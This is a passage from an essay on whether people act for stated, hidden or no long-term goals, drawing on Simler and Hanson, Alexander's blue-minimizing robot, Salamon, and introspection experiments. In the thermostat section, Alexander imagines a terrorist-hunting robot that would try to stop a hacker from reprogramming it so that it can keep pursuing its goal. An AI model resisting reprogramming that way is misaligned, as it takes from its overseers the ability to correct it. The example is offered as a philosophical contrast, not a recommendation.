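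Simler and Hanson (2018), in *The Elephant in the Brain*, apply this reasoning to whole institutions. They argue that people pursue status, allies and mates while professing more respectable aims. The official purpose of schools, for example, is learning, but in a passage that Eliason reproduces, Simler and Hanson say that education is largely about being graded and ranked for employers. In the Ideas Having Sex interview *Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that the biggest mistake of his career was to take people roughly at their word about why they do the main things they do. Tyler Cowen, interviewing him for Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), teasingly summed up the thesis in phrases such as "medicine is not about health". The book makes the milder claim that hidden motives explain a surprising amount of behaviour in each area, and often most of it,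 but operate alongside the official ones.

Simler and Hanson's theory and McClelland's both imply that people describe their motives badly, but they differ about which motives people should get wrong. If people are ignorant of their motives because it helps them look good, they should recognise respectable motives much better than embarrassing ones. Few people would be ashamed of wanting to do good work or have close friends, yet people's reports of their achievement and affiliation motives barely match their stories. The match is worse for power, as Simler and Hanson might expect, but only slightly. If the stories measure motives at all, something other than concealment must explain most of this ignorance, and McClelland's theory is an obvious candidate.

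### A worked case: medicine

Simler and Hanson argue that people in rich countries consume far more medical care than its official goal, health, can explain. Their main evidence comes from large randomised trials in which people given free healthcare used a lot more medicine than those who weren't, but did not end up noticeably healthier. Hanson explains in *More Medicine Doesn't Make You Healthier* that the effects of the extra treatment average out to about zero, which doesn't mean that every treatment is useless.

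Simler and Hanson propose that people also use medicine to show that they care about one another, which they call *conspicuous caring*. Suppose an eighty-year-old man has a bad back, and his daughter insists on a second scan although the doctor has said it won't change the treatment. The scan makes little sense if her goal is to improve his health, but it makes sense if she wants to show her father and brothers that she is looking after him, whatever the result. Quietly reminding him to go for a walk would show them less, even if walking would do his back more good.

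The trials are better evidence about the effects of medicine than about people's motives. The daughter may believe that more scans are better. She can't see the average effect of extra treatment, and if her father's back improves by itself, she will probably credit the hospital. Someone who wants health but is mistaken about how to get it will also consume too much medicine.

To rule this out, Simler and Hanson need cases in which people pass up something they must know would help, and they offer one. Few patients about to have dangerous heart surgery were willing to pay even $50 to learn the death rates at nearby hospitals, although the rates differed widely. These patients can hardly have thought the rates didn't matter to their health. But they may have been frightened, trusted their surgeon, or not wanted to change their plans a week before the operation, and none of these reasons involves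 a hidden goal of showing or receiving care.

A stronger test would vary who is watching. If treatment is partly a display, the daughter should push less hard for the scan when nobody will know she pushed, and her brothers should prefer treatments that others can see them arrange to equally effective ones arranged out of sight. A mistaken belief in scans would make her push just as hard in private. This test could still mislead, since people may give in to relatives' expectations to avoid an argument that evening.

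### Evolved function and goal

Much of the case for hidden motives relies on inferring people's goals from the effects of their behaviour. If a behaviour brings people status and they keep doing it, the reasoning goes, they must be after status. This inference is easy to make too quickly, because actions also have effects that people don't seek. Running a marathon brings both admiration and sore knees, but runners don't run to get sore knees. Admiration is a more plausible goal because people generally like it, and because it probably helped their ancestors to survive and have children. Even so, a woman might run for pleasure and get the admiration as a bonus. Or her friends' warm praise for her early runs may have led her to enjoy running, and she now does it without considering what others think.

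Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, gave the most general version of this objection in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. When calories were scarce, natural selection favoured people who liked sugar and fat, because those who ate more of them left more descendants. A man eating ice cream today inherited that taste, but he is not trying to leave more descendants, even unconsciously, and he may eat enough to damage his health. Similarly, if people's real goal in having sex were to reproduce, they would hardly use contraception. Reproduction explains why people have these desires, but it need not be represented anywhere in their minds.

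Status could work the same way. Selection may have made it pleasant to hold a room's attention and painful to be ignored. A person with these feelings would tend to gain status without planning to. Schultheiss's account of the power motive fits this quite well. He thinks the motive's ultimate goal may be dominance over others, but that people with the motive get their enjoyment from having an impact, which is only a step towards dominance.

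The objection also affects the theory of self-deception. Selection could have produced the novelist's sincere denials much more simply, by favouring people who believe flattering things about themselves. She would then be wrong about why she goes to the circle, without any part of her knowing that she wants admiration and hiding it from the rest of her.

Yudkowsky's argument leaves open whether any particular person has the goal of gaining status. Hunger is an adaptation too, and a hungry man can still have the goal of getting dinner. We can tell his goal from a mere reaction by what he does when something gets in the way. William James, one of the founders of American psychology, made this point in 1890 by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings drawn towards a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in between, whereas Romeo looks for a way round or over a wall that separates him from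 Juliet.

The best reply available to defenders of hidden motives is that people may pursue the same goal by different means. If people find new ways to gain status whenever the old ones fail, then status is probably a goal of theirs and not just a by-product of things they enjoy. Thrash and Elliot's account allows for this, since they hold that many different pursuits can satisfy the same motive. Schultheiss and Köllner describe some evidence of such flexibility, from a study in which members of an oppressed minority talked to members of the majority. Those with a strong power motive were warm and engaging rather than demanding or assertive, and their listeners found what they said more memorable. Someone who could only have an impact by being domineering would have done badly in that conversation.

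But they may have learned this style long before, because it had worked for them in similar conversations. It would be more convincing if they pursued the same goal by a new means that nobody had yet rewarded. Suppose the novelist enjoys reading aloud to the circle, and the circle stops having readings. She offers to edit its anthology. When somebody else gets that job, she starts inviting well-known authors to speak and introduces them herself. These activities have little in common except that they put her at the centre of things, and none of them gets the novel written. If she goes straight to them, instead of trying things at random and keeping whatever brings applause, her behaviour is hard to explain without a goal.

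That goal might still be a short-term one, since each of these activities could win her attention within a few weeks. To show that she is pursuing standing over the long term, she would have to give up some now to have more later. For example, she might spend two years on the thankless paperwork of a literary prize, at the expense of her own writing, because it could one day make her an important figure among local writers. Some people do things like this, but Salamon observes that people plan for status about as badly as they plan for their health. This suggests that such patience is less common than one would expect if status were the long-term goal behind most of what people do.

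## The case that most behaviour is short-term reaction

The reactive view holds that people mostly react and then describe themselves as pursuing goals. The stated-goal and unstated-goal views both assume instead that people are mostly aiming at something. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the reactive view with an imaginary robot.

### The blue-minimizing robot

The robot in Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) has a camera and a laser. Its whole program is to roll forward a short way, sweep the camera around, measure the colours in the image and, if the amount of blue passes a threshold, stop and fire at the blue area before moving on.

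Someone watching would probably conclude that the robot's goal is to rid the world of blue things. They might guess that surgeons use it to destroy cancer cells stained with blue dye, or that the Department of Homeland Security built it to fight terrorists who wear blue uniforms.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, which has no effect, and it does this again on every later visit. If it were trying to reduce the amount of blue, it would shoot the projector. Next, someone covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't stop them unless they are wearing blue, and afterwards it starts shooting yellow things instead of correcting for the lens.

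Alexander also imagines giving the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module cannot read the program and learns about the robot only by watching it, so it concludes, as the observer did, that its goal is to destroy blue objects. Teaching the module how holograms work doesn't change the robot's behaviour, because the program still makes it fire at them. Once the lens is on, the module can see that it is shooting yellow things. It may feel ashamed and wonder why it no longer has the willpower to destroy blue objects.

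The robot asks for advice. One adviser says that robots only care about status and power, and pretend to care about blue to impress potential allies. Robin Hanson suggests that it contains two agents, one opposed to blue and one to yellow, which could take turns. Anna Salamon tells it that robots are not automatically strategic and need special techniques to stay focused. Alexander thinks each is partly right, but that the basic mistake was calling it a blue-minimizing robot. The Department of Homeland Security may have had a goal when it built the robot, but the robot is only a "behavior-executor".

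An observer could still explain the robot's behaviour by a goal if they made the goal more complicated. Perhaps its goal is to minimise whatever currently looks blue to its camera, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means fitting it so closely to existing data that it is useless for predicting anything new.

### From the robot to people

Alexander said in the discussion below the essay that the robot was a metaphor for people. He thinks that people's thoughts and words are by-products of the processes that determine their behaviour, and do not directly control it. He mostly uses "thoughts" to mean the kind people have in sentences.

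Suppose a man goes to the sandwich chain Subway for dinner. On Alexander's account, processes the man cannot observe select Subway because he has heard that its food is low in calories. They then produce the sentence "I should go to Subway tonight because it's low calorie", which he repeats when a friend asks why he went. Alexander compares this sentence to a progress message such as "50% complete", which could be deleted without stopping the program that prints it.

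This example supports only part of the reactive view. The man's explanation is correct, and he presumably cares about calories because he wants to lose weight or stay healthy. If so, he went to Subway because of a goal, though putting his reason into words had no effect on what he did. To support the whole view, Alexander would need a case in which the man went because he was hungry and saw the sign, and thought of the calories afterwards.

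Several readers also objected that the robot's module has no control over the laser, whereas people's reasoning seems to affect what they do. A man who notices he is wearing tinted glasses, for example, can take them off. One reader said that if the robot's program replaced his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, he would conclude that he had lost control of his body, not that he cared about blue. Alexander replied that he would present evidence later in the series. The story can't settle the matter by itself, because he designed the robot so that its reasoning has no effect. It shows that an intelligent observer could be badly wrong about its own goals, but not that people are in that position.

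### Thermostats

Another reader argued that the robot does have a goal, in the sense that a thermostat has one. A thermostat on a workbench seems only to react, switching the heating off when its sensor is warmed, but once installed it keeps a room at the same temperature in all sorts of weather. If someone holds a candle near the sensor, the rest of the room gets colder, which would baffle anyone who didn't know the thermostat was there. Similarly, the robot keeps the number of ordinary blue objects close to zero, but a hologram is a disturbance it can't deal with. On this argument, finding the robot's program doesn't show that it lacks a goal, any more than finding that it is made of atoms would.

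Alexander replied by describing a different robot, which really has the goal of killing terrorists. It would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because more terrorists would then survive. The blue-minimizing robot would let anybody reprogram it. But he conceded that the blue-minimizing robot has a goal by the reader's definition, and said he would then rephrase his thesis to say that such goals depend on the context and that the robot does not reflect on them.

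The rephrased thesis is more plausible, and it still challenges the other two views. A person made up of many thermostats might stay warm, fed and on good terms with the neighbours without aiming at anything more than a day away. The reader thought people have such systems in layers, with the higher ones setting targets for the lower ones, which would leave room for longer-term goals near the top. Alexander replied that all the examples he had found of this theory concerned simple movements, and that it did little to explain things such as how people vote.

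### The button test

Later that month, Alexander suggested a way to tell a goal from an urge. A person is offered two buttons, one that delivers the outcome immediately and one that removes the desire for it. Someone with a goal would press the first and refuse the second, because without the desire they would be less likely to get what they want.

Alexander applies this to a cookie that tempts him while he is on a diet. If the cookie weren't in front of him, he would have no urge to press a red button that teleported one from the shop into his stomach. He would press a green button that removed his urge to eat cookies without hesitation. And if someone took the cookie away and distracted him until he forgot about it, he wouldn't be annoyed when he remembered. He concludes that he has an urge that depends on the cookie being there, and that no part of him has the goal of eating more cookies.

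A boy called Timmy, who wants to be an astronaut, gives the opposite answers. He would press a button that made him an astronaut and avoid one that made him stop wanting to be one. He would be angry if someone distracted him and he missed the deadline for astronaut school. By this test some stated goals are real, so Alexander's position is less extreme than the robot story suggests. He still thinks stated goals have little influence on daily life. His example is someone who believes that helping others is the most important thing but gives away much less than half their income.

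The test has a serious weakness because people usually answer it in words. The robot's module believes it is on a mission against blue, so it would say that it would press a button to destroy everything blue, and would refuse to give up the mission. The module would pass easily, yet the robot would go on shooting holograms. Only people's choices can show which goals drive their behaviour, though their answers about imaginary buttons may show which goals they endorse.

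In real life, a smoker who buys nicotine patches is more or less pressing the green button, which suggests that he regards his craving as an urge. But people sometimes drive to a shop at ten at night for ice cream. The ice cream isn't in front of them, and they are taking some trouble to get it, so their desire is more like a short-term goal than the desire for the cookie in Alexander's example.

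A desire can also pass the test on one day and fail it on another. A woman preparing for a job interview might gladly lose her desire to browse a website about television, then want it back afterwards. The test does not separate stated goals from unstated ones either. The novelist would probably press a button that put her finished book in the shops, but so would a woman who only wanted her writers' circle to admire her. Offering the novelist a book that nobody would ever know she had written would be more revealing.

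### How clever are unconscious processes?

Alexander had argued earlier that people need not compromise with their unconscious desires, and he defended this when he introduced the buttons. He compares such desires to tornadoes. A tornado may destroy a town, but it doesn't want to, so nobody would offer it a few empty villages in exchange for sparing the rest. It may help to indulge an urge occasionally, much as foresters burn some undergrowth to prevent bigger fires, but foresters do this because they understand fires, not to be fair to them.

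Critics, including Hanson, thought that this view underestimates the unconscious mind, which recognises faces and letters without conscious effort. Alexander agreed and added other examples. A chess player seriously considers only a few moves because unconscious processes have already discarded most of the others, and people speak grammatically for years before anyone teaches them what a clause is. But he said that honeybees also do very complicated things, and nobody credits them with human intelligence. He thinks the unconscious is a set of programs that each do one job.

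One critic answered that most unconscious goals are ones people share, such as staying alive, or ones they adopted because they once seemed useful. Someone who decided at school that it was safest never to look foolish might still avoid karaoke at forty, having forgotten the decision. That is possible, but she might also avoid it just because the thought of it makes her feel ill. Skilful unconscious processing makes unstated long-term goals easier to believe in, but it isn't evidence that people have them. The chess player's unconscious skill helps him win the current game, which is a goal he is fully aware of.

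### What a strategic person would do

Salamon's argument in *Humans are not automatically strategic* begins with ordinary inefficiency. She accepts that people have goals in some limited senses: they tell stories about what they are aiming at, look for activities that suit the role, and feel pleased or disappointed by the results. But she lists eight further things that people do not do automatically. Her would-be comedian, who prepares by watching cartoons, would do them if he were pursuing his goal effectively:

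- ask himself what he is trying to achieve
- work out how he could tell whether he had achieved it, and how to track his progress
- become curious about anything that would help
- gather that information, for example by asking how other comedians learned
- test many different methods, including unfamiliar ones, and keep track of which work
- put most of his remaining effort into the methods that work best
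- make sure that he really wants to be a comedian, and settle his doubts in advance so that they don't keep draining his energy
- use his surroundings and the people around him to keep himself motivated

Salamon's examples are familiar, though she did not measure how often people take these steps. People spend years training for a career "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries. People who type all day with two fingers never try a typing course. People who are good with numbers worry about illness and car accidents, and take precautions, without looking up which risks are largest.

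Salamon thinks this happens because people's verbal reasoning is better than the systems that motivate them. She can understand that the glass floor of a tall building will hold her, or that ice cream is unhealthy, without feeling any differently about either. The robot's module is a little like this, since it understands holograms while the laser keeps firing at them. But Salamon thinks that people, unlike the robot, can override their impulses with some difficulty, and can retrain them. Someone who walks across the glass floor often enough may stop being afraid of it.

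Her estimate of people's reasoning is less convincing. She guessed that perhaps 5% of people could understand why the eight steps would help, even after someone pointed them out. When a reader objected, she admitted that she might be underestimating people, and reported that when she and some friends asked five people what a sphere was, three knew. Another reader thought at least 95% of people could understand the steps, and suspected that the sphere question only tested whether people knew the word.

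A greater difficulty is that someone can have a goal and pursue it badly. The eight-year-old in Salamon's calculus example would fail the test however much he wanted to pass. In *Urges vs. Goals* (2012), she describes Joe, who studies for long hours and is proud of his drive. At his desk he doodles and looks out of the window, and he has never read an article someone sent him about which degrees lead to the highest earnings. Joe's goal still seems to influence his behaviour by getting him to his desk, though it does little for him once he is there.

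In a 2026 post about Salamon's essay, the blogger Chris Lakin explains the same kind of behaviour differently. He asks why people who say they want to learn Chinese download the language app Duolingo, and why those who say they want to get fit choose only whatever is most fun and sociable. His best guess is that they are optimising for something else. This is close to the unstated-goal view, and he thanks Simler and Hanson for discussing it with him.

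Some of Salamon's examples are hard to explain by hidden motives. Typing with two fingers, for instance, doesn't impress anyone. She also asks why people spend their Saturdays "enjoying themselves" without noticing which activities they enjoy. One man replied that he had spent much of his youth playing an online shooting game and always stopped in a fury. If people are this careless even about their own fun, where they have little reason to hide what they want, their carelessness about learning Chinese is weaker evidence of a hidden motive.

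### Errands, costs and borrowed plans

One of Salamon's readers pointed out that people plan ordinary errands quite well. Someone who wants new shoes can think of a shop, work out how to get there, and remember on the way that another shop to the east is closer. Few other animals could do anything like this. Another reader agreed, but thought this ability evolved for problems such as finding food or detecting a disloyal friend, and works badly for questions such as how to make millions of dollars with a laptop over five years.

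The shoe shop example counts against the claim that people only react, because the shopper changes her route for shoes she can't yet see. It counts less against the claim that people rarely act for *long-term* goals, because she finds out that afternoon if the shop is shut, while the comedian gets no such quick feedback.

Other readers argued that not planning can be sensible because planning takes time. A guess that is usually good enough may be better than a perfect answer that arrives too late. Someone who needed fifty years to calculate the winning lottery numbers would still need an income in the meantime. This can explain some of Salamon's examples. One two-finger typist said he had practised typing with ten fingers for days, then given up because he expected to become only about 5% faster. It does not explain the salary example very well, since checking takes a few hours and the training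 takes years.

People also leave much of their planning to others. They take degrees because the people around them respect degrees, and they trust a car's brakes because everyone else drives. A friend who has done twenty bungee jumps may reassure them more than a diagram of the rope. The reply in the discussion was that this is half right, because other people's advice is better than nothing but changes slowly, while the jobs that pay well change fast. Still, people who rely on advice can have goals. A student who asks her aunt which courses lead to good jobs is trying to get a good job, although she lets her aunt do most of the thinking.

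### Planning as a learned custom

The woman who rings a friend on Wednesday to arrange a run on Saturday is still a problem for the reactive view. A more radical version of the view denies that people have a general ability to plan for the long term. According to this version, people pick up separate routines from one another, and these look like planning. "Find someone to run with" is common advice, and on this account she follows it because that is what people who want to get fit do.

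Many school leavers, for example, start comparing universities at about the same age because their friends are doing it and their teachers expect it. It would be surprising if they had all independently worked out what would be best for them at forty. The same may be true of smaller plans. A man who orders a cake a week in advance may be following a custom he has learned rather than looking ahead. Another man may like cake just as much but never have thought of ordering one early.

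Supporters of this idea argue that people could hardly learn such behaviour from its rewards. The cake arrives a week after the phone call, and in between the man has done hundreds of other things. This makes it hard to work out which action earned the reward, a difficulty that researchers who study learning call the *temporal credit assignment problem*. People can avoid it by copying others. They tend to imitate those who succeed, so routines that happen to work spread through a society, and over many generations behaviour comes to look well planned even if hardly anyone is planning. Some roles also require people to talk about their goals. The founder of a technology company, for example, is expected to have a vision, and may acquire one as part of learning the role.

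The evidence for this view is mainly introspective. People who watch themselves making plans notice familiar routines rather than a calculation about the future. Relying on introspection is awkward here, because the view also holds that people misunderstand their own behaviour. A routine can also serve a goal, even if someone else invented it. Most people learned how to read a bus timetable from someone else, and they use it to get where they want to go.

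The woman's behaviour when the standard advice fails would be more informative. Suppose her friend moves away and nobody else will run with her. If she was only following a custom, she will probably stop running, or wait for another tip. But she might start leaving her car on the far side of town on Friday nights, so that she has to run there on Saturday to fetch it. Nobody recommends this, and it would be strange to do it without a goal.

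### Does the argument undermine belief too?

Alexander thinks that people describe one another as having goals largely because it helps them predict what others will do. One reader replied that the same could be said of beliefs. If goals are only a convenient fiction, beliefs may be too, and then it is hard to see what it means to try to find out the truth about the robot. The reader had been treating himself as having beliefs and the goal of improving them. If people don't meet some strict definition of having goals, he thought, it would be better to drop the definition.

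Alexander's story partly answers the objection. The module has accurate beliefs about holograms although its supposed mission has no effect on the laser, so beliefs could be real even if goals were not. But this does not account for the goal of finding out the truth or persuading other people of it. The objection is strong against the claim that people have no goals at all, but much weaker against the claim that most of what they do serves no long-term goal.

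Alexander's own conduct fits the weaker claim better. At the end of the robot essay, he listed the topics for the rest of the series and told a reader to expect a partial answer in about two weeks. He published the button test eleven days later. Salamon could point out that a waiting audience gave Alexander an immediate incentive, though Alexander had announced the series himself.

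## Whether people can report what moves them

*The limits of introspection* gives some of the evidence Alexander promised in the robot story for his suggestion that people make up their own goals as they go along, just as they make up goals for others. It draws on a 1977 review that encouraged many psychologists to distrust what people say about their reasons. More recent experiments have found that people can describe their reasons quite accurately, at least when choosing between things like rented homes.

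### The identical stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe a study that they presented to shoppers as a consumer survey. Fifty-two people looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best quality, and explained their choice. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked whether position might have influenced them, nearly everyone denied it, and most seemed to think they had misheard or that the interviewer was mad.

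A *confabulation* is a sincere but false explanation of one's own action. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people usually arrive at true explanations in the same way as false ones. They infer what would plausibly cause such an action rather than remembering the process that led to it, so they are right when the plausible cause is the real one. For example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that no one he strongly disliked was there.

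In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers. They said their mothers used Tide, or they liked the box.

These students may have been partly right. If 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, the word pairs made no difference to about half of those who gave it. For that half, their mothers' laundry may well explain why they thought of Tide. The other half still had to know the brand to name it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. They also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own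 guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

Critics have concentrated on the stocking experiment. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have caused the choices. Shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right and switched whenever the next pair was at least as good as the last. With identical stockings, this rule always leads to the rightmost pair. But if so, it is odd that no shopper mentioned the rule. A philosopher commenting on Newell and Shanks suggests that the question invited confabulation. No pair was better than the others, so shoppers had no good reason for their choice, and any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. That would make the experiment a poor test of introspection in general.

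This is a good argument against generalising from the stockings. But people in a dark room can usually tell that they can't see colours well, while the shoppers did not notice that they had no reason for their choice. Feeling sure of a reason is therefore poor evidence of having had one.

Hubacher Haerle, in *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, points out that the position of the stockings could also have influenced the shoppers' choices through their reasons. Perhaps the pair on the right looked nicest because of where it was, and a woman chose it because it looked nicest. Her explanation would then be true, even though she didn't know why that pair looked nicest. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that researchers have confused introspection of a decision with knowledge of what caused it.

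A woman who took part in the survey knew she was trying to pick the best pair. The study is evidence that she didn't know what made one pair seem best, but not that she was wrong about her goal.

### The swapped photographs

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants often failed to notice the swap, a failure psychologists call *choice blindness*. Hubacher Haerle describes how they easily came up with reasons for a choice they had not made.

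Suppose a man chooses a photograph of a woman with a serious expression, and a researcher secretly switches it for one of a woman who is smiling. If he then explains that he liked her smile, the smile can't be why he made his choice. This is harder to explain away than the stocking result, because he presumably did have a reason for preferring the first face. Hubacher Haerle accepts that the reasons people gave in these experiments could not have been among the causes of their choices, but he replies that people rarely face such elaborate deception in ordinary life. The man also has fairly good grounds for believing that he chose the photograph in his hand, since people don't expect a researcher to switch it.

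Choice blindness therefore shows that people can invent a reason and mistake it for a memory. Related experiments suggest that the invented reason can change their later attitudes. But choice blindness doesn't show how often people invent reasons when nobody has tricked them. If the man had been given the photograph he chose, he might have given his real reason. To find out, researchers need some way of knowing people's real reasons.

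### A hundred choices between homes

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) inferred people's reasons from a long series of choices and compared them with what the same people reported. Their five studies had 1,144 participants in all. In two studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In a third study, participants chose between real films, described by the quality of features such as plot and dialogue, and then had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had picked. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them that they would have to report it.

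The researchers' basic model assumes that a person gives each attribute a weight, which reflects how much it matters to them, and picks the home with the higher total value:

value of a home = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the home's score on an attribute, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. People often simplify such choices, so the researchers also fitted models with three possible shortcuts. A person might consider only one attribute, treat all the attributes they care about as equally important, or notice which home is better on each attribute but not by how much.

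For example, suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else.

| | Size | Kitchen | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.415 |
| Home B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.425 |

If she uses the full method, she chooses Home B, because its excellent kitchen just makes up for its size. If she considers only size, or only which home is better on each attribute, she chooses Home A. Across 100 choices, differences like this let researchers estimate both her weights and her method. Only 40% of participants used the full method. Earlier studies had assumed everybody did, which probably made some people's accurate reports look mistaken.

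After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each shortcut. For each person, the researchers then correlated the reported weights with the weights inferred from their choices. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the study of films.

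About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to remember. But excluding everyone who did this still left averages of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less accurate about their method of choosing. Between 35% and 47% described it entirely correctly, while Morris and colleagues would expect one in six to do so by guessing.

People varied widely around these averages. Some reported their weights or method almost perfectly, while others did worse than chance. Questionnaires about self-reflection and insight did not predict who would be accurate, so people who feel they know themselves well may be no better at this than anyone else.

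### Why the researchers tested observers

People can report their motives accurately without introspection. A man who has just chosen the larger home 90 times can notice the pattern, as could anyone who watched him. He might also know that most tenants care about size and guess that he does too. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

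Morris and colleagues applied a demanding version of this test. They paired new participants with people from the first study of homes or the study of films. Each observer saw all of their partner's choices, estimated the partner's weights and method, and earned more money for a more accurate answer. The original participants had received no such bonus. Even so, they did better:

| | Average correlation for the person choosing | Average correlation for the observer |
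|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.80 | about 0.63 |
| Films | 0.57 | about 0.32 |

They were also between 24% and 35% more likely than observers to identify the method correctly. Observers scored high enough on homes to suggest that inference can explain much of what people know about their own choices, but people seem to know more than they could infer.

That extra knowledge might still not come from introspection. A woman may know from experience that she hates small flats, while an observer does not. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, nor were observers more accurate when they resembled their partners in background. They suggest a better test would be to change how people choose in a way that nobody would expect, such as with a subtle visual cue, and see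 whether people report the change. The stocking study was a crude version of this test, and the shoppers did not report what had influenced them.

Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. The scientists mainly underestimated how well people know what they care about. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and inferred weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, predicting 0.32 on average. But the scientists were almost exactly right about how many participants would describe their own method correctly, predicting 36% on average.

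### Reporting selfishness

*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, a preprint reporting five experiments with 2,191 participants, includes motives that are more embarrassing to admit than caring about kitchens. Participants reported how much they wanted different outcomes, and the researchers compared these reports with the preferences that the participants' choices revealed. Some of the choices concerned helping other people, and others had no moral side.

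People's reports correlated strongly with their choices and were more accurate than observers' guesses. When the researchers shifted some people's preferences about helping others, those people's reports changed accordingly. This is evidence against the idea that people simply recite a fixed theory about themselves, because someone who calls himself generous only because he likes to think so would presumably have kept saying it after his preferences changed.

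However, people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they wanted to help others. Reports can still correlate strongly with motives, because a strong correlation mainly requires the two to rise and fall together. If three people are willing to give away £1, £3 and £5 but say they would give £3, £5 and £7, the correlation is perfect even though each person overstates the amount by £2.

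Memory errors may make people's accounts of themselves even more flattering. *Motivated misremembering* (Carlson, Marechal and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments in which people divided money between themselves and anonymous partners, then recalled how they had divided it. Participants tended to remember being more generous than they had been.

These findings partly support Simler and Hanson's theory of hidden motives, since people's reports were least reliable when the truth was unflattering. But the theory also depends on people being largely unaware of such motives. In these experiments, people's reports still tracked how much they wanted to help others, so the distortion was limited.

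### Why the older and newer findings differ

The older and newer studies mostly asked people about different things. Nisbett and Wilson studied influences that few people would regard as reasons, such as the position of stockings or a word memorised earlier. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people had in front of them and were deliberately weighing. A person can know that they care about size when choosing a home without noticing that one home seemed larger because of where it appeared on the page.

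Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows in which people accurately reported what had influenced one of their judgments but not another. Women read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and reported how each detail had affected their judgments. For her intelligence, their average reports correlated at 0.94 with the details' actual effects. For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. Other women, who hadn't read the file and had only brief descriptions of the details, did about equally well on intelligence and equally badly on liking.

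Nisbett and Wilson take this to mean that both groups relied on common beliefs about what affects such judgments, which happen to be right about intelligence. But the researchers compared group averages, and an observer who knows how people generally react can match the average even if each reader knows her own reaction much better. The match on intelligence therefore doesn't rule out private knowledge. The result for liking is harder to reconcile with private knowledge, because if most readers had known what affected them, their average report should have been roughly right. But that result rests on only five details, so chance may have had a large effect on the correlation.

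Wilson later attributed the limits of self-knowledge mostly to how the mind works. *Self-knowledge* (Wilson and Dunn, 2004) holds that much of perception, personality and attitudes is inaccessible to consciousness, and that introspection cannot give people direct access to it. Someone could accept this and still expect people to report how much they cared about a kitchen.

The newer findings are also compatible with the unstated-goal view. Choosing between two homes in a table is highly deliberate, and McClelland expected explicit motives to matter in deliberate choices. His theory would therefore predict accurate reports in these experiments, and the results are little help in explaining a long-term pursuit such as spending twenty years restoring clocks.

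### From kitchens to careers

Morris and colleagues think that influences may be harder to report when nobody has set them out as explicitly as in a table. People choose a career or a spouse without such a table. A student deciding whether to study medicine, for example, may never think of "my father will be proud" as an attribute of the course, although it may affect how attractive the course seems.

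People can also know how much weight they gave each feature of a choice without knowing the goal behind it. A woman might accurately say that location mattered most when she chose her flat, without knowing whether she wanted a short journey to work or an address that would impress her colleagues. Either goal would give location the same weight. To tell them apart, researchers would have to offer her a choice between a flat near work in an unfashionable area and one in a fashionable area further away.

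Delay makes accurate reporting harder. Participants in these experiments explained choices they had just made, but people explain their careers and marriages years later. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that explanations would become more stereotyped with time, as people forget what influenced them and cite what usually influences people instead. By then, some of what people do at work has also become habit, and they may explain their habits wrongly too.

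Sociologists who interview people about major decisions have to deal with all this. Small and Cook, in *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, identify five ways in which the answers can mislead:

- People may deceive the interviewer.
- They may remember wrongly.
- They may make their actions sound more reasonable than they were.
- They may describe as intended something that they more or less drifted into.
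- They may give a single motive when they had several.

A doctor who says "I always wanted to help people" could be making all five mistakes in six words.

On the other hand, people think about whom to marry for much longer than they think about an imaginary flat, and they often talk it over with friends. This may help them know their reasons better, or may only give them more practice at explaining their choice. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, treats it as an open question whether self-knowledge in this broad sense is continuous with introspection of simple mental processes. Researchers can't test this with marriage the way they did with homes, because nobody chooses a spouse often enough.

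### What it takes to know a motive

According to Hubacher Haerle, someone knows their motive for an action only if their belief about it identifies something that helped cause the action and is right for some reason other than luck. He also considers a stricter requirement, that the cause must be relevant and not just trivial.

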